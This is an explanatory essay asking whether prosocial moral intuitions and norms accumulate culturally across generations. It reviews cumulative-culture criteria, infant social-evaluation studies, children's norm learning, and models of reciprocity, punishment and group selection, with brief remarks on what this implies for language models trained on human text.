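# Do prosocial moral intuitions accumulate culturally across generations?

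## What would it mean for a moral intuition to accumulate?

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another, such as skills, stories, beliefs and rules. Each generation inherits most of this from the one before, changes some of it and passes it on. In technology the changes often add up, so engineers today build on the work of thousands of predecessors. Some writers believe that morality works in a similar way, with fairness, cooperation, curiosity and respect for other people's autonomy building up over the generations, while cruelty, greed and hatred recur without accumulating.

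The asymmetry claim is that prosocial intuitions accumulate across generations but destructive impulses do not. "Prosocial" here means benefiting other people or one's group, often with some personal sacrifice. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because language models learn from the written record of human culture. If decency accumulates in that record while malice stays scattered and unconnected, a model trained on it should learn more good than bad.

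### Published versions

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer defends the optimistic half of the claim. He argues that social change tends towards moral improvement, though with setbacks and no guarantee. In his view, the filters that determine which rules and practices reach the next generation are "morally non-neutral", and institutions store the gains. One of his examples is that as societies grow, they share the benefits of cooperation with more people and on fairer terms, and bias against outsiders falls. Because Sauer locates progress in institutions rather than in individual minds, his book better supports the claim that rules accumulate than the claim that intuitions do.

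More recent versions concern AI. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on making AI systems act in line with human values, describes a process of "pattern absorption", in which a system takes in the moral regularities implicit in human-generated data. According to the paper, the result could be stable if the moral sense an AI acquires this way resembles the human one closely enough and includes a robust disposition to care for humanity. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, goes further and predicts that a superintelligence descended from language models will carry humanity's "hard-won wisdom about cooperation and defection". It treats cooperation as the state into which complex systems settle and defection as a pathology, comparable to cancer. The essay also acknowledges that the training text records cruelty as well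 as kindness, so its prediction needs something like the asymmetry claim to explain why the wisdom should outweigh the cruelty.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI in small steps, argues that culture has no built-in moral direction. It says that cultural evolution no more aims at human thriving than natural selection aims at the welfare of animals. It adds that selection at several levels and deliberate human steering have held back some of the worst cultural variants.

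### Impulse, intuition, norm, value and behaviour

Suppose a hungry stranger knocks at a farmhouse door. The farmer feels a sympathetic urge to help him, and perhaps also an urge to slam the door. Both urges, considered apart from any rule about them, are impulses. She also judges at once, without reasoning, that it would be wrong to send him away hungry, and this judgement is a moral intuition. Everyone in her valley knows that a household is expected to feed travellers, and people shun a household that refuses. This shared rule, with the approval or punishment behind it, is a norm. She may also care about hospitality in general, enough to criticise the local rule where it falls short, and such a lasting view of what matters is a value. She then hands him some bread, which is behaviour.

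People can share without feeling sympathy. A farmer may give away bread because she fears gossip, and a visitor who counted loaves would notice no difference. A habit can also be common without being a norm. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) defines injunctive norms as rules about what is forbidden, obligatory or permissible. Theft violates such a rule, whereas walking backwards is merely uncommon.

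Intuitions, norms and virtues also pass between generations in different ways. A child cannot copy an intuition directly. She sees what people do, hears the rule and watches what happens to those who break it, and after some years a breach may strike her as wrong. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, hold that people come innately prepared with certain intuitions, from which cultures develop virtues. If so, most accumulation would occur in the virtues and norms, while each newborn would start again with the raw intuitions. This difference also makes it unfair to compare learned norms of kindness with bare impulses of anger.

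### The ratchet and its four requirements

A ratchet is a toothed wheel or bar that moves in one direction only. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello made it the standard image of human culture: someone invents a primitive tool, a later user improves it, others adopt the improvement, perhaps unchanged for many generations, and then somebody improves it again. Definitions of the idea multiplied. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed them and drew out four core criteria:

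- Someone produces a new or modified behaviour, or a new product of behaviour such as a tool.
- Other individuals or groups acquire it through social learning.
- What they acquire improves performance.
- These steps repeat, so that one improvement follows another.

A stone cutting tool can meet all four criteria. A toolmaker strikes flakes from the stone at a new angle, apprentices learn the technique, the edge cuts better or lasts longer, and a later toolmaker finds a way to thin that edge further. By contrast, Mesoudi and Thornton point to meerkat pups that learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced. The habit spread by social learning, but no meerkat modified it further, so nothing accumulated. Changes in the popularity of first names don't meet the criteria either, because the new names are no better than the old ones.

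Homing pigeons provide the clearest animal case of accumulation. Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released single birds twelve times from a farm 8.6 kilometres from their loft, so that each could settle on a habitual route. They then flew each bird twelve times with a newcomer, replaced the older bird with another newcomer, and continued for five generations in ten separate chains. By the end of the fifth generation the routes were 1.2 kilometres shorter than at the end of the first. Birds that made the same number of flights alone shortened theirs by only 0.05 kilometres, and pairs that stayed together did not shorten theirs.

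A later analysis, *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* (Banerjee, Francisco and Kao, 2026), simulated seven ways in which two birds might combine their routes. Only simple averaging, with both birds given equal weight, matched both the efficiency of the real flights and the degree to which experienced birds led them. On this account, averaging shortened the route because different birds err to different sides of the straight line home and their errors cancel, so no pigeon had to recognise a better route. Improvement across generations is therefore weak evidence that anyone has been selecting better versions. It would be weaker still for morals, where errors may all lean the same way. If everyone in a community distrusts strangers, averaging their opinions doesn't reduce the distrust.

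Mesoudi and Thornton add five extended criteria, which researchers have so far found only in human culture. Later traits may depend on earlier ones, as calculus does on arithmetic. Lineages may branch, and people may recombine traits from separate branches. A trait may take on a new function, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges first made for castle and cathedral doors. Culture may also create new standards of performance, as the motor car did for rubber tyres.

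Even humans can lose culture they have accumulated. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the loss of complex tools in Tasmania, where researchers think demographic changes made the skills harder to preserve. It also counts norms and institutions among the "social technologies" that accumulate.

### What counts as improvement in a norm

The rule about feeding travellers easily meets three of the four core criteria. One household starts to feed people who arrive after dark, and children and neighbours take up the practice. Later generations add that the guest eats first, and later still that nobody may harm him under the roof. Whether the rule meets the fourth criterion, improved performance, depends on how performance is measured.

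The measure of performance is sharpness for a blade and distance for a pigeon. Mesoudi and Thornton define performance as whatever features of a trait people themselves desire and judge favourably, and they treat it as a proxy for fitness. Fitness may be genetic, roughly the number of surviving offspring, or cultural, indicated by wealth or social status. They concede that the field has done too little work on the concept. Improvement in this sense need not be moral, so a more effective way of humiliating outsiders would qualify if the people who practised it valued the result.

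A norm can do well for the person who holds it, for the group that shares it, or by a moral standard, and these can pull apart. Suppose that the valley amends its rule so that households feed only travellers who bring goods to trade. The farmer saves grain. The valley keeps its useful visitors and grows richer. The destitute traveller goes hungry. Two of the measures have risen and the moral one, on most views of morality, has fallen. (Whether success of the worldly kinds is ever evidence of moral quality is a further dispute.)

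Art raises the same difficulty. Sinclair, Ursell and colleagues (2022), in *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, asked whether music meets the four criteria and had trouble with improvement. Whether a stone axe fells a tree doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the value of a piece of death metal depends on the listener, who may find it deeply satisfying or a torment. It is therefore hard to say that music has improved since Beethoven in the way that rockets have. Norms lie somewhere between tools and music. Whether a village that shares food survives a bad winter is a matter of fact, but whether it treats strangers justly is a judgement made by someone who grew up under some set of norms. A culture that changes its norms will often change its standards for judging them too, so later generations will tend to see the change as an improvement whichever direction it took.

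Much of the confusion about moral accumulation comes from failing to distinguish persistence, spread, elaboration and improvement. A norm persists if people still hold it generations later, spreads if more people hold it, becomes more elaborate if it gains parts such as exceptions, ceremonies and penalties, and improves if it rises on some stated measure. For example, a code of hospitality could persist, spread and gain rules about seating without leading people to feed more strangers. *The transition from animal to human culture* (2023) observes that animal traditions commonly spread and persist without improving or becoming more complex. Harmful norms can spread too. In the mathematical model of *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022), they are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

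Even for technology, the evidence of accumulation is thinner than confident claims about it suggest. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, looked for data showing that tools grow more complex over generations and found only a few datasets, which were unrepresentative and often measured different things. *Is human culture cumulative?* (2021) extends the doubt from complexity to improvement, arguing that nobody yet has enough evidence to test it properly. These gaps don't show that technology fails to accumulate, which would be hard to believe, but they do mean that the case of technology can't be used to prove that moral intuitions accumulate.

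### Open-ended culture

For about two decades, many researchers held that the ratchet sets humans apart. Morgan and Feldman (2024) dispute this in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance (heritable changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence unchanged) and other effects of parents on their offspring. They found both cumulative change and faithful transmission outside human culture. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?*, Morgan gives the example of leafcutter ants. A young queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and over millions of years the fungus in the nests has become genetically different from the wild kind. Such systems accumulate changes for a while and then reach limits. Morgan says human culture can keep accumulating them because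 people can build and remember very long sequences of steps, with goals nested inside other goals.

The anthropologist Eli Elster illustrates the difference in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* Chimpanzees might gradually learn which rocks are best for smashing nuts, up to the limit of what a fist can swing. Tying the rock to a stick overcomes that limit, and leverage, once discovered, can also be used for throwing and cutting. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes optimising the use of phenomena a culture already exploits from adding new ones, and attributes the open-endedness of human culture to the second.

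This is awkward for the asymmetry claim. If ants can accumulate, we learn rather little by showing that some prosocial norm has accumulated. Open-endedness also has no moral direction, since people who can nest one rule inside another can make laws of caste as readily as laws of asylum. Any asymmetry would have to arise in what people choose, remember and enforce, which is where Sauer places it with his non-neutral filters.

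It is also unclear whether moral change has an endpoint. Fairness might be like the pigeons' route, with a best form that cultures approach and then have no reason to leave, so that later generations would add little. Or it might be like technology, with each advance raising questions that nobody could have asked before, such as what people owe to animals or to the unborn. Quick intuitions fit the first picture better, since a child has to be able to pick them up easily, while bodies of law, which take years to master, fit the second.

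### What evidence would settle it

To confirm that prosocial intuitions accumulate, researchers would need a lineage of norms, in historical records or an experiment, in which people modified a norm, their successors kept the change and built on it, and later versions did better on a measure fixed in advance. They would need a comparison like the pigeons that flew alone, to rule out that each generation would have reached the same norm unaided. They would also have to separate intuition from behaviour, for instance by checking whether people still judge a refusal to share as wrong when nobody is watching and no penalty follows. The claim would be weaker if the apparent gains depended on wealth or policing and disappeared when those did, or if norms changed over time but lost as many improvements as they gained.

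The other half of the claim, that destructive impulses do not accumulate, is easier to refute because it allows no exceptions. Refuting it would take only a few well-documented lineages in which people inherited a harmful norm or practice, refined it and passed the refinement on. Supporting it would take a broad search that found harmful practices starting over each time. The search would have to compare prosocial norms with harmful norms rather than with urges such as rage, because an urge has no parts that a later generation could add to.

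Even if this half of the claim is false, prosocial intuitions might still accumulate faster than the other kind, or slip back less. This weaker claim would still favour a learner trained on the human record, but someone would have to measure both rates on the same scale to establish it.

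## Are fairness and helping inborn, or learned from others?

A moral intuition can accumulate culturally only if each generation learns at least part of it from the one before. If every infant were born with the same sense of fairness, later generations could add to it only through slow genetic change.

Children can acquire an intuition after birth without it being cultural. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, distinguishes between learning from other people and learning about them. West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc until it is safe to eat, and a child who relied on trial and error would probably die of cyanide poisoning first. A girl who finds out that her brother hits back when she grabs his toys has learned something about brothers, and she needed no help from earlier generations to learn it. Only learning from others passes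 on a competence that somebody already had, which cultural selection can then act on. This kind of learning does not require lessons. Heyes describes adults who "leak" their morality through emotional behaviour and choice of words, so a child may learn as much from a grandmother's wince at a greedy guest as from a rule.

### Three accounts of the moral sense

In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, Hamlin (2013) argues that people are born with a moral core, which evolved because it allowed unrelated people to live and work together. The core includes concern for others, liking for people who cooperate, dislike of those who don't, and a readiness to see wrongdoers punished. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who worked with her on the first infant studies, holds a similar view. Neither denies that culture matters, and Hamlin expects experience to turn the core into a moral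 sense that differs from one society to another. On this view, as on Haidt and Joseph's, any accumulation would occur in what culture adds to the core.

Chudek and Henrich (2011) argue in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* that people mainly inherit a capacity for norms. People are born ready to notice and remember their community's rules, want to follow them and resent those who break them, while culture supplies most of the rules. They think this capacity evolved after our ancestors came to depend on shared know-how and on coordinating with their neighbours. People who quickly learned the local rules avoided punishment and did better, so genes for the capacity spread. They also think that life under cooperative norms favoured genes for kindness, so they allow for some inborn prosociality.

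The pressures that sustain a norm work regardless of its content. If neighbours shun anyone who breaks a rule, people are better off obeying it, whether the rule is to share meat or to reshape babies' skulls. Chudek and Henrich list skull deformation among the damaging norms that societies have maintained, along with a form of cannibalism that spread disease. An inborn capacity for norms would therefore allow moral rules to accumulate without determining which ones do.

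Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the capacity to follow norms is partly cultural. Those who think it is inborn point out that every culture has norms, that norms affect survival and reproduction, that children take to them early and without teaching, and that adults obey them even when they have nothing to gain. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet departs from what an adult has just done, and six-year-olds will make a sacrifice to punish an unequal division between two other people. Heyes accepts that norms are crucial to human cooperation but doubts that we inherit mental machinery specialized for them. She argues that genes supply general-purpose learning processes, which do many jobs in many species, and that the explicit side of norm-following, which involves reasoning and thinking about other minds, develops in childhood through interaction with other people.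 She calls a culturally built mental skill like this a "cognitive gadget". Reading is similar, since children get both books and the ability to read them from other people. Heyes presents her account as a hypothesis to test against the inborn view.

These accounts differ on how much of morality could accumulate and how much could be lost. An inborn core would survive the collapse of every institution, but a gadget might be lost if one generation of children grew up without the right people to learn from. This is why Heyes gives parents, teachers, politicians and lawyers more responsibility for preserving normative thinking than they would have if it were inborn.

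### Helpers and hinderers

Much of the case for an inborn core comes from experiments with babies. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested infants of six and ten months. Each infant watched a shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a helper pushed the climber to the top, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it back down. An experimenter then put the helper and the hinderer within reach. All of the six-month-olds and 14 of the ten-month-olds reached for the helper, according to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers. The researchers concluded that this capacity to evaluate others is "universal and unlearned".

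Later experiments from the same group tried to rule out simpler explanations. In one, a mechanical claw replaced the puppet in need, while the other puppets made the same movements as before. Infants then had no preference, presumably because a claw has no goal to help or hinder. In another, ten-month-olds saw a puppet repeatedly choose one toy over another while two other puppets watched. Later, one of these two lifted a door that gave access to the toy the puppet liked, and the other lifted a door to the toy it had avoided. Infants strongly preferred the one that opened the way to the liked toy, but not if both puppets had been offstage earlier and so could not have known which toy was wanted. In 2013 Hamlin reported that between 75 and 100 per cent of infants had chosen the helper in each of these studies.

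Other researchers had less success. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that in the original show the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and collided with the hinderer on the way up. Infants might simply have liked the shape they had seen with the bounce, and in Scarf's experiments they favoured whichever character went with the bouncing. In response, Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the bounce against social cues. She traced the preference to the climber's gaze towards the hilltop, which shows the infant what the climber is trying to do.

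That exchange left open whether infants reliably prefer helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, exactly as expected by chance. Heyes cites a 2018 review in which only 37 per cent of the experiments by outside researchers had found the preference. The largest test came from ManyBabies, a project in which laboratories around the world run the same infant study. Its team, led by Kelsey Lucca, tested hundreds of infants across dozens of laboratories and reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) that it could not reproduce the preference.

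This result is strong evidence against a robust preference for the helper in the hill show among infants under a year old. Infants may still favour helpers in other scenes, or come to do so later. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis prompted partly by the ManyBabies failure, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers who watched characters help, comfort, harm, or divide things fairly and unfairly. About 64 per cent preferred the prosocial character, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may be lower. The preference is probably real, but much weaker than the near-unanimous choices of 2007.

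Infants' preference for helpers may also be rather limited. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 141 infants recorded puppet shows over the internet. When one puppet always returned a dropped ball and another always took it away, the infants looked more at the helper. When a puppet broke its pattern once in five acts, the preference became unreliable, and it disappeared if the inconsistent act came first. Real people are seldom perfectly consistent, so an infant with this ability alone could learn little about the characters of the people around her.

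Even if the preference is real, it need not be inborn, because a six-month-old has had six months to learn, usually from people who feed her and pick her up when she cries. Heyes thinks that moral psychologists too readily treat early behaviour as innate. One of her examples is contagious crying, which can look like inborn empathy. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, but they cry more at recordings of their own cries and less at the cries of a six-month-old. Inborn concern for others should not produce that pattern. It makes more sense if babies learn to connect the sound of crying with distress by hearing themselves cry while distressed. They would be learning this from direct experience rather than from other people, so even if Heyes is right about crying, the example does not support cultural accumulation.

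An inborn moral core would not be purely benevolent. Infants in Hamlin's experiments preferred puppets that harmed a hinderer to puppets that helped one, which might be an early sense of justice. They also preferred puppets that hindered a character unlike the infants. Hamlin suggests that both preferences may come from a single tendency to like the enemies of one's enemies. If so, the beginnings of hostility to outsiders are as old as the beginnings of fairness, and culture could build on both from the start.

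### How children come to share like the adults around them

The evidence for social learning is much stronger for children old enough to talk and play games for sweets or coins. Researchers often use the dictator game, in which one player receives money or treats and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. Young children play this game in much the same way across societies. Adults' choices differ a good deal between societies, and by middle childhood children behave more like the adults of their own society.

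*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) summarises a study of six societies by House and colleagues (2020). Children aged four to fifteen watched a video of a local adult before choosing between a generous and a selfish option. The adult said either that the generous choice was right and the selfish one wrong, or that both were fine. Children in all six societies chose the generous option more often after hearing that it was right. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and grew through childhood, and by ten the children's choices were comparable to those of local adults. Children thus begin to diverge by society at about the age when they begin to respond to what adults say is right. Neither version of the video recommended selfishness, so the experiment could not show whether children would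 follow an adult who praised it.

Other experiments suggest that children may learn from others how much to share. In the United States, children aged four to nine gave fewer sweets after an experimenter suggested a selfish amount than after a generous suggestion. It made no difference whether the experimenter said what the child should give or what most children give. Children also responded when they saw two or three people make the same choice, but not when they saw one person make it several times. They seem to have been looking for the custom of a group, not just imitating whoever was in front of them.

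Outside the laboratory, newcomers have to work out norms that nobody announces. Schroeder, Darling and Blake tested whether children can do this in a study of 99 nine- to eleven-year-olds from the Boston area. Each child first divided 13 quarters with an unnamed child from their own neighbourhood, then watched a slideshow tour of an invented "Neighborhood X". Half saw actors playing residents put litter in the bin, return dropped money and clean graffiti off a wall. The other half saw the same actors drop the litter, pocket the money and spray the wall. The children then answered questions about how people in Neighborhood X behave and divided another 13 quarters with a child who supposedly lived there.

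After this short visit, children who took the unpleasant tour expected residents to behave badly in ways the slides had never shown, such as keeping a neighbour's parcel. They also gave less to a child in Neighborhood X. Their median gift was five quarters, compared with six among children who took the pleasant tour, and their odds of giving a smaller amount were more than three times as high. The pleasant tour did not reliably raise giving above what the same children had given at home, perhaps because 72 of the 99 had already given away at least six of their 13 quarters, leaving little room for an increase. Still, nothing here suggests that children learn more readily from good examples than from bad ones.

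The visit did not change the children in any general way, either. When the experimenters later asked for help with a dull coding task, the children's willingness depended on how they saw their own neighbourhood, and the tour made no clear difference. Adults can be just as adaptable. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania often move between camps, and a study that followed them found that their contributions to a common pot matched those of their current campmates better than their own contributions in earlier years. This flexibility helps keep local norms stable, because newcomers adopt them. It also means that generous behaviour may show only that a person has read the local rules correctly, not that they hold a moral intuition, which should stay with them when they change groups.

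### How a rule could become an intuition

The social heuristics hypothesis, which the psychologist David Rand and colleagues developed, explains how such an intuition might form. In daily life, people deal with the same neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, and cooperation usually benefits them because those who cheat lose partners. People who find that cooperation keeps working turn it into a habit and stop calculating. When they then play a single anonymous round with a stranger in a laboratory, their first impulse is still to cooperate, even though selfishness would earn them more. If they stop to think, they may notice that the usual reasons don't apply. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who decide quickly will cooperate more than people who deliberate, at least if they come from places where cooperation is beneficial.

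*Habits of Virtue*, an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand, tested whether people could form a habit of cooperation within one session. Participants first played an economic game under conditions that produced either a cooperative or a selfish "culture". In different games afterwards, those from the cooperative culture trusted and gave more than those from the selfish one. Both habits carried over even though the payoffs had changed, so the experiment shows that people internalise whatever behaviour their surroundings reward.

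Other evidence also suggests that gut reactions can be trained. Heyes describes an experiment in which people saw another player smile while they grimaced, or grimace while they smiled, just 16 times. Afterwards they tended to grimace at smiles and smile at grimaces. Brain studies also suggest that people internalise norms. According to Chudek and Henrich, following local norms of cooperation activates the same reward circuits as receiving cash, while breaking a promise activates regions that override automatic responses.

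It has been harder to establish whether intuition favours cooperation. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, review the adult experiments, most of which rush some participants and make others wait. Two meta-analyses found that encouraging intuition modestly raises cooperation, with a stronger effect where people trust one another. For giving that isn't part of a common project, the average effect is close to zero. Findings for children also conflict, with some experiments reporting more sharing under time pressure and another reporting less helping. The pattern fits a learned habit of cooperating better than a general impulse to be kind, but this evidence is weak because the average effect is small and the results are mixed.

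Margoni and colleagues then ran their own study, with 537 children in Milan aged three to ten. Half had to answer within ten seconds, and the other half had to wait at least ten seconds before answering. In one game, each of four players received four sweets and could put none, two or all of them into a common bowl. The experimenter said the sweets in the bowl would be doubled and shared equally. Each sweet a child put in brought her only half a sweet back, but the group did best if everyone gave everything. Other games tested giving, honesty and the acceptance of unequal offers, and the researchers combined the results into an overall prosociality score.

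At three, children who answered quickly were clearly more prosocial than those who waited. By nine or ten the difference had gone, because the slower answers became more prosocial with age. There was no evidence that the quick answers changed. The researchers say they cannot tell inborn intuitions from learned ones with this design, since a three-year-old could have been born with a cooperative impulse or picked it up in a cooperative family. But the result counts against the idea that children steadily absorb the norms of school and society into their intuitions between three and ten.

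The combined score also hides some differences. At age three, the gap between quick and slow answers was largest for honesty and weak for the common bowl, and the researchers found no evidence of a gap for simple giving. Older children were more likely than younger ones to lie when they had to answer at once, but more honest when they had to wait. An earlier study of adolescents found that intuition favoured selfishness in a game like the one with the bowl. All the children in the new study came from one Italian city, and none played without a time rule, so the ages at which these changes occur may well differ elsewhere. If the pattern holds, children can get better at acting on a moral rule for years without the rule becoming their first impulse.

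## How could cooperative norms build up over generations?

Children who learn to share like the adults around them will preserve a stingy custom as readily as a generous one. For cooperative norms to accumulate, people have to keep good rules, and better rules have to replace worse ones. Theorists of cultural evolution mostly explain the first by reciprocity, reputation and punishment, and the second by imitation and competition between groups.

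The obstacle in every case is free-riding. Suppose twenty households share an irrigation ditch, and each owes two days' work every spring to clear it. A household that stays home saves two days' work and still gets its water, because the other nineteen clear the ditch. If every household stays home, the ditch silts up.

### Reciprocity and reputation

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) discusses five mechanisms that can favour cooperation, starting with kinship and direct reciprocity. Kinship favours help for relatives, who tend to share the helper's genes, so it can't explain why unrelated households clear a ditch together. Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. Suppose the giver of a favour loses c and the receiver gains b. Two neighbours have a chance w of meeting again after each exchange, and each stops helping for good once the other refuses.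 Helping is then worthwhile when w × b is greater than c. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, the chance of another meeting must be greater than one in three.

Reciprocity works less well in larger groups. If a household stops clearing the ditch because one neighbour shirked, it also hurts the eighteen who did their share. Models of repeated cooperation predict that reciprocity will rarely sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are very closely related (Henrich and Boyd 2001, *Why People Punish Defectors*).

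Reputation extends reciprocity to people who have never dealt with each other. In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, each person has an "image score", the number of times she has helped others, which people consult before deciding whether to help her. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants responded to such scores. According to the review, whether it is worth helping others to earn a good reputation depends on the size of the population, how reliably news travels and the number of future dealings, so someone who passes through only once has little to lose from a bad reputation.

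People also have reputations in several groups at once, and these can conflict. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, extended the standard models to allow for this. They found that, under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in a smaller group undermines reputation in a larger one. For example, an official who gives her cousin a public job may gain more standing in her family than she loses in her city. Family loyalty and fairness to the city are both prosocial, so a growing concern for reputation could strengthen one prosocial norm while weakening another.

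### The arithmetic of punishment

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put their main result in the title of a 1992 paper: "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". The basic calculation is short. Complying with a norm costs c, and each of k punishers imposes a loss p on anyone who violates it. A violator saves c but loses k × p, so complying pays when

kp > c

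Clearing the ditch takes 2 days' work, so c is 2. Suppose each punisher refuses to lend tools to a household that shirked, and each refusal makes the household lose half a day, so p is 0.5. With four punishers, a household that shirks loses 2 days, as much as clearing the ditch takes, so it is indifferent. With five, it loses 2.5 days, and clearing the ditch becomes the better choice.

Henrich and Boyd's version of the inequality also allows for mistakes. If each punisher overlooks a share e of violations, the expected loss falls to k × (1 − e) × p. Five punishers who each miss one violation in ten still impose an expected loss of 2.25, but if they miss one in five, the loss falls to 2, which is no longer enough.

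Chudek and Henrich's point that sanctions work regardless of a norm's content follows from the inequality, because the value of the water does not appear in it. A household receives the same water whether it works or shirks, so the benefit cancels when it compares the two options. (In a large group, the extra water a household gets from its own two days of digging is too small to matter.) The same inequality applies to foot-binding if c is the girl's pain and lost labour, and p is what her family loses each time a neighbour rules her out as a bride. If kp is greater than c, families will bind their daughters' feet even if the practice makes the whole village worse off.

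Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, note that researchers developed many of the models to explain large-scale cooperation and only later found that they apply to any equally burdensome behaviour, including foot-binding and female genital cutting.

With the same numbers, a harmful norm is hard to abandon. If five neighbours are ready to punish, a family that thinks foot-binding is cruel loses 2.5 by refusing and saves only 2. The family is better off refusing only if three or fewer neighbours would punish it, so at least two would have to change their minds first. Punishment alone therefore cannot produce the asymmetry.

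*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions how broadly the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title applies. In one of their models, punishers targeted only free riders, and Boyd and Richerson found a stable state with substantial cooperation. Their result that punishment can stabilise any behaviour came from another model, in which punishers also punished people who cooperated but failed to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* doubts that people do this. It proposes that people punish free riders to recruit their labour, and if so, they have little reason to enforce a norm that yields nothing. Customs such as foot-binding suggest that people sometimes enforce harmful norms anyway, but don't show how common this is.

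### Why anyone bothers to punish

Punishing takes time and may end a friendship, so a household that clears the ditch but leaves the scolding to others does better than one that does both. Researchers call such a household a second-order free rider. If enough households behave this way, fewer than five punishers remain and households gain by shirking again. The villagers could punish the second-order free riders too, but that would have similar drawbacks, so households would again do better by leaving it to others.

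Henrich and Boyd's solution relies on people copying those who do well and copying what most people do. In their model, copying the majority, or conformity, has a weight α between 0 and 1, and copying the successful has the remaining weight. Without punishment, α would have to exceed 0.5 to sustain cooperation. Henrich and Boyd consider this very unlikely, because people who conformed so strongly would never adopt anything new.

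Much less conformity is enough to sustain punishment. When nearly everyone cooperates, the only violations are occasional mistakes, so punishers rarely have to act and earn almost as much as people who never punish. If people make mistakes at a rate e, and each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by φ and the violator's by ρ, then the strength of conformity, α, has to exceed only about e × φ / ρ. With e = 0.05, φ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.02.

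If conformity is even weaker than that, the argument still works at a higher level of punishment. Nobody has to punish a non-punisher unless one person has shirked by mistake and another has then overlooked it by mistake, which is rarer still. People therefore lose less by enforcing the norm at each higher level, until even very slight conformity outweighs the loss. Enforcement at that level makes punishing worthwhile at the level below, and so on down to the work on the ditch.

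The evidence for these habits is mixed. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish uncooperative partners even when they won't meet again. But when Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) let players in economic games learn from one another, the players tended to copy the highest earners, who were the most selfish. Krasnow and colleagues (2012) found that people punished in ways likely to bring them better treatment later, not simply because someone had broken a norm. Real communities often use a simpler solution and pay the enforcers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that in many places where people share a resource such as a fishery, those who catch cheats keep the fines.

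### Copying better-off neighbours

Copying successful people spreads shirking within a village, since shirkers have two extra days, but it can spread cooperation between villages. A visitor from a village with a silted ditch sees bigger harvests next door, asks how the neighbours manage it and takes their rule home. Boyd and Richerson modelled this process in 2002, and in 2009 they modelled a related one in which people move to prosperous groups and adopt their rules. Neither process requires any group to collapse, so both can work much faster than conquest.

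The visitor may bring home a stated norm without the behaviour that goes with it. The anthropologist Lee Cronk has described how Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. The Mukogodo are poorer than their neighbours, so their sons have more trouble finding wives. They probably borrowed the stated norm from those neighbours, who have higher status. The norm spread without changing how parents treated their children, and a generous norm could spread in the same way.

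Ostrom also describes a case that comes close to the ratchet. Water users in California worked out rules to stop people from draining a shared groundwater basin, and surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted them. This meets most of Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria, but it would meet them all only if the later versions kept improving on the earlier ones.

### Competition between groups

Cultural group selection is the spread of norms because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because outsiders copy them. Darwin suggested something similar in *The Descent of Man*. In the modern version, punishment first makes many different norms stable, and groups settle on one or another partly by accident. Suppose one village punishes people who neglect the irrigation ditch, another punishes people who plant on an unlucky day, and a third punishes families that leave their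 daughters' feet unbound. All three norms can last, because in each village the punishment for breaking the norm (kp) is greater than the cost of following it (c). But only the first village's norm keeps it well supplied with water, so that village grows, founds new settlements and attracts migrants, and its norm spreads with its people.

This process favors norms that help a group succeed against its rivals, whether or not those norms are morally good. A norm that makes young men better raiders may do well, and a norm that makes some members miserable without weakening the group may survive indefinitely. But where members' welfare affects the group's success, competition gives cooperative norms an advantage that punishment alone does not.

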